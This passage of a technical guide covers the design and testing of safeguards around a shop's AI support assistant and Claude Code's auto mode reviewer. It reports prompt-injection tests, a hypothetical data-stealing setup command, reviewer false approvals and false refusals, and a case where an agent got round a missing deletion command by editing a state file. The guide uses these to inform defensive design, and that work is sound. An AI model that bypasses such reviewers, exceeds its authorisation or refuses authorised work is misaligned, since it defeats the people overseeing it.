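Both the Cisco and the ETH researchers suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. How certain the model must be depends on the costs of error, an approach that *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies to automated decisions in general. Let p be the probability that an approval is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and H the cost of asking somebody. Approving automatically is cheaper if

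(1 − p) × L < H

If a wrong approval loses the shop $60 and each approval saves it $3, the probability that an approval is right must be above 95% for the shop to come out ahead on average. But if the model assigns a probability of 97% to approvals that are right only 85% of the time, the shop loses an average of $9 on each one to save $3.

The ETH researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the token for its decision. They compared this with the share of participants who had made the same choice, using the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when it is perfect. The value of r was 0.51 for GPT-4o but −0.02 for GPT-4.1, the model that agreed with the majority most often. GPT-4.1's confidence therefore gave no useful signal about when people would disagree. Its probabilities averaged 97%. The researchers connect this with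 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but OpenAI doesn't class GPT-4.1 as one, so the cause is unclear. GPT-5 reported no probabilities, and neither does GPT-6 Astra.

Even for GPT-4o, the results of deferral are less impressive than they look, because people would still have had to make almost every approval. The researchers accepted the model's approvals only at 100% confidence and its refusals at 50% or more. It then decided 64.3% of cases and never allowed anything the user had refused, though in 30% of those cases it refused something the user had allowed. The study's totals imply that the model refused about 65% of all requests anyway, so nearly all the decisions it kept must have been refusals.

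Developers can ask a model to state its confidence even when the provider hides token probabilities. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models from early 2025 often gave confidence scores above 85% for wrong answers, and became more overconfident as they reasoned longer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the stated confidence of reasoning models matched their accuracy consistently better than that of other models. These findings are compatible, because a model can be better calibrated than others and still be overconfident. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) states that the match between stated confidence and accuracy is inconsistent across settings, and that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models.

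A safer method is to choose the threshold from measured errors, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the shop has 1,000 past approvals with known correct answers, and 600 score above a proposed threshold. If six of those are wrong, the measured error is 1%, and the true rate could be as high as about 2% at the 95% confidence level. This estimate holds only while new requests resemble the old ones, and attackers write different requests. A message that tricks the model into a wrong approval may also score above the threshold, so no person would review it.

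### The late toaster

A model can reasonably decide whether to accept the customer's late return, provided that approval can't do much harm. Here, approval only gives her an $8 return label, which the shop can cancel until she uses it. She gets her refund after a worker has checked the toaster. A cap of 50 labels a day limits the shop's possible postage loss to $400 a day. Whether someone may read another customer's address would be an unsuitable decision for a model, because the shop could withdraw permission but couldn't make the reader forget the address.

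Code first applies fixed rules, checking that the order is hers, is no more than 44 days old and has had no earlier request for an exception. If any check fails, the code refuses the request without calling the model. The last check stops her from trying one excuse after another.

Two recent systems also apply rules before consulting a model. *ToolFence* (2026) consults a model judge only when its structured rules don't cover a legitimate next step. Janus, a system surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), sends requests that its rules haven't approved to an assistant that can ask the user. The judge in *ToolFence* grants permissions that later calls can reuse, which saves time but repeats any mistake. The shop should therefore have each late return judged separately.

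The database supplies the dates and the customer's earlier returns. The customer controls only one input, her explanation, so an isolated model without tools reduces it to a category such as illness or late delivery before the deciding model sees it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from authority to change its limits. If her message claims that a manager approved 60 days, the code keeps the limit at 44 days, because managers record approvals in the staff system.

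The model must answer exactly `allow` or `refuse`, and the code treats anything else as a refusal, even "allow, but only this once". Since models turn down many legitimate requests, every refusal includes instructions for reaching a person, who can grant the exception within the same 44 days. If staff keep overturning refusals of requests that cite illness, the shop can write an ordinary rule for those cases and stop sending them to the model.

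## Approving risky actions: people and model reviewers

If the model refuses a customer's late return, the customer can appeal to a person. Many systems also ask a person to approve risky actions, but this protects the shop only if that person reads the request. Most of the evidence on whether people read these requests comes from programming agents, which may ask permission dozens of times in an afternoon to run commands that could delete files or publish secrets.

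### Why approval prompts wear out

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. It says that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them, a problem it calls approval fatigue. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

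A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands were probably harmless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject, but users also reject plans because they want the work done differently.

Users often avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let any Python program run, and such a program can do nearly anything the user can.

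Prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use programming agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% among those who didn't. Heavier users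 may hear of more incidents and also approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve without close checking in four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey can't show that diffs cause better approvals, but people plausibly check more when they can see the effect of what they are approving.

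### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and has since made the default, a second model approves most of the actions that used to need a click. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes the order of checks. Leaving out some exceptions, it is:

1. **Fixed rules.** Rules written by the user or the company allow an action, refuse it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code.
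2. **Exempt actions.** The agent may read files, and edit those in its working folder, without review. Certain protected files are an exception.
3. **Fast filter.** For everything else, a model answers with a single token whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Reasoning check.** If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.

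The program fails closed, so an action without a readable verdict doesn't run. A refusal goes back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. If a run has no user to ask, the action stays blocked.

The hand-over limits how often an agent can retry, but three attempts still give it a better chance of a false approval than one. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of being wrongly approved, the rate Anthropic measured on real overreaching actions, at least one of the three would be approved 43% of the time.

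In the March design, the reviewer saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive excuse, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It removed tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The current version also gives the reviewer the project's standing instructions and any notes that the surrounding application adds.

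In Anthropic's tests of alternative designs, the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions when it was also given the explanations and results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

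### Anthropic's measurements

The March post gives error rates for the fast filter alone and for both checks together:

| Test | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | False approvals | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False approvals | 1.8% | 5.7% |

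The second check runs only on actions that the filter has flagged, so it can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. It removes most of the false refusals but also approves some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include harm that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true rate could also be well above or below 17%.

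In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

For its August post, Anthropic compared the reviewer with people. An outside research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the reviewer refused 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

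The vendor ran this study on its own product. The testers knew they were in a test and were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer protecting a company's live database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to the test conditions, though bored testers may tire faster than people who care about the result.

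The testers in the study caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. The two tended to miss the same commands, so a second check would have added little.

Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence for the reviewer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, and a similar reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, cut their success rate from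 19.03% to 5.83%.

### The Permission Gate test

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request had an answer key listing what the agent was authorised to change. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond the answer key, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a false-approval rate of 81%.

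The reviewer never saw 51 of the 115, because they were edits to files in the project folder. For example, when the usual deletion command wasn't available, the agent opened the file that listed the stored objects and removed the entries. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can check and undo them through version control, but that doesn't help if the file controls a live system. This is a failure of complete mediation, and a better reviewer model would not have fixed it. Most edits in the working folder are still exempt, according to the current documentation.

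Of the actions it did see, the reviewer wrongly approved 64 of 91 (70.3%) and wrongly refused 22 of 69 (31.9%). Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

### Why the results differ

| Study of Claude Code | What the reviewer faced | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real work by its staff | 17% | 0.4% |
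| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | Ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same actions, with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The last two rows come from a November retest of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same benchmark. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the three reviewers approved 54–93% of unauthorised actions during the original tasks. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers refused authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones. Verdicts also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 unauthorised actions, Claude Code's reviewer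 approved 13, 10 and 16.

Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the retest, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool outputs. For example, a user might ask to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose, when the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. A careful person with the same information could have made the same mistake. The high rates therefore partly measure how well a reviewer guesses unstated rules, which isn't necessary for recognising a "clearly dangerous" command.

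The reviewer could still have refused when the request was unclear. In its March post, Anthropic describes an agent that is asked to "clean up old branches" and deletes every branch on the server that matches a pattern. Anthropic states that auto mode would block this because the request was vague. But in Ji and colleagues' branch-cleanup tasks, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

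A stronger model didn't prevent false approvals, which rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the reasoning stage, which the program treats as a refusal. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false refusals rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits worked much better. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence such as "delete only alex's files in the development area", false approvals of the recorded actions fell to 8–26% across the three products, and false refusals to 2–3%. When the agents redid the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real instructions often aren't.

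Codex's reviewer, which rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is, still made some errors. In one run it rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage looked small or reversible. An ordinary ownership check would have refused any of these actions that touched someone else's files, although a programming agent may need a model to work out which files a complicated command affects.

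### Sandboxes and review by hand

On the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protection against prompt injection is non-deterministic by nature. He prefers a sandbox, an isolated environment in which fixed rules restrict the files and network connections a program can reach. His point about fixed limits is stronger than his point about randomness, because a sandbox that blocks all connections to unknown servers still blocks them when a prompt injection has led the reviewer to approve one.

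After the August figures, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent tests. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program before the tests, supposedly to download "model files". The program steals data, but the command looks like routine setup, so he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

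Sandboxes have drawbacks too. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and an agent that must reach the network or the company's servers can't be fully isolated. A sandbox and a model reviewer can be used together. Anthropic recommends fixed "deny" rules where a user needs a guarantee. If a user only tells the agent "don't push", the reviewer checks the conversation for that message each time, and the limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation.

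Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though it found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers in that study faced a long series of nearly identical prompts, and the advice concerns a few important decisions. The advice makes sense if the approval request looks very different from those prompts.

### What a good approval looks like

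*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists choices that designers face, including what the person approves, when the system asks, which answers it offers and how much it shows. For a shop, five properties matter most:

- **Rare.** Code decides every case that a rule can settle, and asks a person only about the rest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted their agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.
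- **Outside the chat.** The request goes to a page that neither the model nor the person chatting controls. Otherwise an impostor can confirm his own requests, as with ServiceNow's agent.
- **Exact.** Code fills in the values from the shop's records. If the model writes the summary, it can describe a $900 refund as a "small adjustment".
- **Bound to one action.** The approval covers the values on the page, works once and expires. The page has no "always allow" button.
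- **Backed by fresh proof.** The approver confirms with a passkey or another strong factor, even if already logged in.

The last of these is step-up authentication. Without it, a thief who had copied a staff member's session cookie could approve refunds for hours. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions an administrator setting in Cursor, another programming tool, that offers four responses to an action: allow, warn, require step-up or deny. Step-up authentication establishes who approved an action, but doesn't ensure that they read it. If every $20 refund required a passkey, staff would soon confirm those without reading them too.

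A model can help before the request reaches the approver by flagging anything odd in the customer's account of events. The approval page should show the model's warnings but no reassurances. Staff who see "no problems found" 50 times will probably start to rely on it, and an attacker would then need to persuade only the model.

### A $900 refund

Customer 4471's $900 espresso machine arrives with a cracked boiler, and she reports it in the chat. The model writes `refund(order = 90577, amount = 900)`, which is above the assistant's $200 limit.

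Like the original refund rule, this limit ignores earlier refunds, so the model could split the $900 into five refunds of $180 and never need approval. The condition for asking a person should therefore count them:

`needs_approval if order.refunded + amount > $200`

The enforcement point then handles the request like this:

1. The code checks the owner, the purchase date and the amount still refundable. If any check fails, it refuses without troubling anyone.
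2. Since only the $200 limit stands in the way, the code saves a pending refund and reserves the $900 against the order. The assistant tells the customer that a member of staff will look at it.
3. The code sends the request to someone with authority over refunds of this size, who can't be the customer or the person who entered the request.
4. The approver opens it in the staff system and sees the values below.
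5. She compares the customer's photograph with the order, chooses "approve" and confirms with her passkey.
6. The code checks that nothing has changed, pays the original card and logs the approver, the values she saw and the proof she gave.

| On the approval page | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 4471 | Login session |
| Order | 90577, espresso machine, bought 8 days ago | Order database |
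| Amount | $900.00 of $900.00 refundable | Order database |
| Paid to | Original card, ending 3316 | Payment record |
| Earlier refunds | One, $60, for a kettle | Refund history |
| Customer's explanation | "The boiler is cracked" | Customer, unverified |

To bind the approval to these values, the code computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the pending refund that changes if any value does. It stores the fingerprint with the approval and pays only if

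hash(refund about to be paid) = hash(refund shown to the approver)

If planted text later leads the model to request a different amount or order, that request gets a new fingerprint and needs its own approval. The code also marks the approval as used when it starts the payment, so a second call can't reuse it.

The customer doesn't need step-up authentication here, because a thief who gets into her account gains nothing from a refund to her own card. If that card has been cancelled and she wants the money sent elsewhere, she must confirm the new destination with a second factor before the request reaches staff. The approval page then shows them that the destination has changed.

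Suppose the shop handles 3,000 refunds in a month with 20 working days, and 60 of them exceed the limit. Staff then review three refunds a day, rather than the 150 they would review if every refund needed approval. An approver with three requests has time to open the photograph and phone the customer if something looks wrong. If nobody responds within a day, the code releases the reservation without paying the refund and passes the case to a supervisor, who has to start a new approval.

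## Testing the integration and running it

The $900 refund passes through an order database, a policy engine, an approval page and a model. The first three should behave the same way each time, so the shop can test them like other software and refuse to launch if any test fails. Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, so the shop has to measure its error rate and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

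### Testing the code without the model

The most useful test of the ordinary code replaces the model with a stub, a short program that returns prepared tool calls. The developers log in as a test customer, and the stub always requests the worst action the rules permit. It requests the largest possible refund on every order the customer owns, and it repeatedly tries to change her email address to one an attacker controls.

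Under the shop's limits, the stub should get three refunds a day of up to $200 each, all paid to the original cards, and the customer should get a few emails asking her to confirm a change she didn't request. If the stub gets anything more, a check is missing. A hijacked model can therefore cost the shop at most $600 a day through one account without a person's approval. If that is too much, the developers have to lower the limits, because a better model would make the loss less likely but no smaller.

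A second stub returns calls that the rules forbid, such as refunds on other customers' orders, for negative amounts or for more than the price paid. It also returns calls with an added customer number, incomplete calls and empty responses. The code must reject all of these. When the stub sends ten identical refund calls at once, the code must pay only one.

The developers should also break the code on purpose. If they delete the ownership condition from the refund policy and every test still passes, none of the tests covers ownership. All these checks take seconds and need no calls to a model, so the developers can run them after every change.

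### How much a clean test proves

Stubs don't show how often planted text misleads the real model, or how often the model turns away an honest customer. Suppose the model reads 300 notes with planted instructions and follows none of them. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the trials are independent. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

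(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Showing that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding, by the retry formula. Cutting that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of about 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to show. For something like an email change, writing a check in ordinary code takes much less work.

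If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the shop needs roughly 4,700 trials to show the same 0.1%. If the developers fix that failure, they can't count the other trials as clean, because the fix changes the system. They need another test, preferably with attacks they haven't seen. When Apollo Research tested auto mode, it shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and retested with another set that the company never saw.

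### Repeated runs and small samples

None of the 720 attacks on auto mode succeeded, but these were 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.4%. If a model that resists a scenario once will nearly always resist it again, the test amounts to only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%.

A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in a discussion of model testing, covers the cases in between. If each scenario runs m times and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1):

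| Correlation ρ between runs | Effective trials | Upper limit on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from the test, because all 720 results were the same, so a cautious buyer should use 4%. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports both kinds of limit for one of its results with no failures: 4.95% if the coding agents' solutions are independent, and 11.29% if only the 25 tasks are.

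Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such grouping made the standard error on one reading test appear to be a third of its correct size. He also shows why adding new scenarios helps more than repeating existing ones. In his worked example, running every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, whereas adding questions can keep reducing it.

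Finding attacks that work only occasionally still requires repeated runs. An attack that succeeds one time in twenty has an 86% chance of going unnoticed in three runs and an 8% chance in 50. *The Instability of Safety* found that a small model's response in a single run differed from its usual response for about 7.5% of harmful prompts. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), testers who run each prompt only a few times underestimate the risk in operation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs. The shop could run a large set of attacks once to estimate the overall rate, then repeat the most promising ones 50 times each, as an attacker would.

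When a test does contain failures, the shop needs a range. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions, or about nine. The Wilson interval for an observed rate p̂ in n trials is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For nine misses in 52, it runs from about 9% to 30%. If an agent makes three independent attempts at such an action, the chance that the reviewer approves at least one is therefore anywhere from 26% to 65%.

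*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. The more common formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), usually gives too narrow a range. With no failures, it gives 0% ± 0%. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates the Wilson interval, and *evalci* (2026) handles repeated runs.

These ranges apply only to attacks like those in the test. Defences tested only on fixed attacks do worse against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for 12 well-known defences, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) confirmed it for agents. The attacks in the auto mode test were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models tested, so someone who practised on the tested models might do better.

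The shop needs a lower rate if the code allows mistakes to cost more. The model that approves late returns can waste at most $400 a day on postage, so a few hundred trials are plenty.

### Changing the model

A test result applies only to the versions tested. Anthropic lists the versions of Claude Code and Codex in its comparison, and notes that a new release of Codex's reviewer a week earlier could change the results. The shop can handle changes like this:

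1. **Pin the version.** The application asks for a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one. The model's instructions, settings and tool descriptions share one release number with it.
2. **Repeat the tests.** The new release goes through both stubs, then the same measured tests as the old one.
3. **Run it without effect.** For two weeks, the new release receives copies of real chats. The code logs the tool calls it writes but doesn't carry them out.
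4. **Switch gradually.** The new release handles 5% of chats at first, and the old one stays ready.

In step 2, the developers should compare the two releases case by case. Miller also recommends this because it removes noise from differences in difficulty between cases. Suppose that out of 500 planted notes, the new release resists 12 that the old one followed but follows three that the old one resisted. If the releases were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The three new failures still need attention. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's reviewer, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

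The run without effect, like replaying old requests against a new policy, is good for finding requests from honest users that the new release handles differently, but it may include no attacks. It also can't test the new release far into a chat, because the customer is replying to the old release. The new release reads real customers' data, so it needs the same limits on what it can read as the old one.

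The shop should repeat a small set of tests every day, even when it has changed nothing itself, in case the provider has changed something. It also needs a tested replacement well before the provider retires the model.

### Slow answers and outages

Putting a model in the login path adds a delay, a cost and another way for login to fail. Suppose the shop's login works 99.95% of the time and the model's service works 99.5% of the time. If every login needs both and they fail independently, customers can't log in for about four hours a month, up from 22 minutes without the model.

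Attackers can drive up the cost of model checks, because anyone can submit a login. At $0.002 per check, 100,000 legitimate logins a day cost $200, but a thief who tries five million stolen passwords adds $10,000. Cheaper checks, including the limit on attempts, should therefore come first, and the model should check only the few logins that pass them and still look suspicious. Anthropic similarly limits the cost of auto mode's reviewer by running the reasoning check only on actions that the fast filter flags. The reasoning check can also reuse nearly all of the filter's processing, because only the last instruction is different.

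The code also needs a time limit for the model's answer. For late returns it could look like this:

```
try:
    answer = ask_model(request, timeout = 5 seconds)
except any error:
    answer = "refuse"

if answer == "allow":
    issue_label()
else:
    offer_a_person()
```

If the code allowed the return after an error, a dishonest customer wouldn't have to persuade the model. He could paste in a text too long for the model to process, or wait for a busy evening. A backup model solves this only if it has passed the same tests.

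A system that fails closed can still serve honest customers. While the model is down, they can request refunds through a website form that sends the same call to the same enforcement point. Unattended work may have no alternative route. The March version of auto mode ended the run when the reviewer had refused too many actions and there was no user to ask.

### What to log

Each tool call needs an entry that somebody can understand a year later without asking the developers:

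| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer 4471, session 8c1f, logged in with a passkey | Finds whose account it was and what proof she gave |
| Assistant | `support-assistant`, release 14 | Separates its actions from hers |
| Authority | Token number 7731: refund order 90312, up to $60 | Shows whether the assistant had too much access |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Finds other calls affected by the same fault |
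| Policy version | `refund-policy` 22 | Lets staff rerun the decision |
| Arguments | `order = 90312, amount = 60` | Preserves what the model asked for |
| Facts | Owner 4471, paid $60, refunded $0 | Shows what the rule was applied to |
| Decision | Allow, no approval needed | Shows which check let it through |
| Result | Paid, with time and payment reference | Connects the decision to the money |

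The entry holds the token's number but not the token itself, because a thief could use the token. The code writes the entry before it pays and adds the result afterwards. If it can't write the entry, it doesn't pay. The assistant has no tool that can edit or delete entries.

Many companies couldn't fill in the first two fields. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*, 43% of organisations surveyed use shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents act under people's identities.

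*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 26% were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access unsupervised.

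The survey's publisher, Illumio, sells software that divides a company's network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Illumio (2026) calls itself "the breach containment company" in an August press release, and it benefits if customers worry about agents with too much access. The 70% also doesn't mean that these companies have stopped approving agents' actions altogether. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative, because the same people answered both questions and were much less confident when the question was specific. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar problem from research by Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products.

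### Limits and alerts

A log helps during an attack only if somebody hears about it in time. The shop can combine automatic limits with alerts:

| Event | What the code does | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Three refused tool calls in a row in one chat | Removes the refund and email tools from that chat | Support staff, who take over |
| Refused calls on several accounts from one device | Blocks the device from the assistant for a day | The security team, in a daily report |
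| Ten ownership refusals in an hour across the shop | Carries on refusing | The engineer on call |
| $1,500 in refunds by the assistant in an hour | Stops the refund tool | The engineer on call and the refunds manager |
| Errors or time-outs on 5% of model calls | Sends customers to the website form | The engineer on call |

These thresholds suit a shop with 150 refunds a day averaging $50. Another shop should set its own from a few weeks of logs. If honest typing errors cause an average of two ownership refusals an hour, and the errors are independent, ten or more in an hour should happen by chance about once in two and a half years. Real errors aren't independent, and a newsletter with a misprinted order number could set off the alert in minutes, so the alert should call an engineer rather than shut anything down.

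Many companies only record or review cases where an AI agent exceeds its scope. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 38% of organisations require human approval in such cases, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically.

### The revocation drill

The attackers in the Drift theft used their stolen tokens for at least ten days before anyone revoked them. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response take 15 hours on average, according to a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. If the hourly cap on refunds only paused the tool until the next hour, an attacker who reached the cap every hour would cost the shop $22,500 in 15 hours, compared with $1,500 if staff cut off the assistant's access within the first hour.

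Twice a year, someone who didn't build the assistant should shut it out, using only the written instructions:

1. Save a test customer's delegated token and start a timer.
2. Disable the assistant's own credential at the authorisation server, so that it can't get new tokens.
3. Cancel its database accounts, its key for the model provider and any pending approvals.
4. Try the saved token against every service. Some services may accept it until it expires, which should take no more than five minutes.
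5. Stop the timer when every service refuses it. Check that customers can still log in, log out a lost device and request a refund on the website.
6. Issue new credentials and confirm that the old ones still don't work.

Step 4 is the most likely to produce a surprise, such as a courier system that never checks expiry times. Staff should repeat the step with a copy of each long-lived key.

The shop also needs to remove credentials when an experiment ends. *Enterprises trust their AI agents are scoped correctly*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many with working credentials still in place. If the assistant's own credential expires every 90 days unless its owner renews it, a forgotten assistant loses its access automatically.

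### Acceptance checklist for the shop

Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production. In the shop, that owner signs this list before launch and again after any major change:

| Area | The assistant passes if |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named person answers for it and can switch it off |
| Account recovery | Reset links go only to addresses verified before the chat began |
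| Authority | Each token names the customer and the assistant, covers one task and expires within five minutes |
| Secrets | A search of a day's model inputs finds no tokens or keys |
| Policy | A solver finds no permitted refund on a stranger's order, and the refunds manager has approved sample decisions |
| Forbidden calls | The second stub gets nothing it shouldn't, and deleting any condition makes a test fail |
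| Worst permitted calls | The first stub gets no more than $600 per account per day, and the owner accepts that loss |
| Reading | Searches, caches and memory never return another customer's data |
| Approval | Refunds that take an order above $200 wait for a person on a separate page, and any change to the amount cancels the approval |
| Measured errors | The test report gives the number of scenarios, the runs of each and a 95% range, with false refusals broken down by customers' language |
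| Model changes | The version is pinned where possible, and a tested replacement is ready before the retirement date |
| Outages | With the model, policy engine and log switched off in turn, the assistant pays no refunds without a policy decision and a log entry |
| Log | Someone outside the team can reconstruct a refund from the log alone |
| Revocation | In the last drill, every service refused the old credentials within ten minutes |
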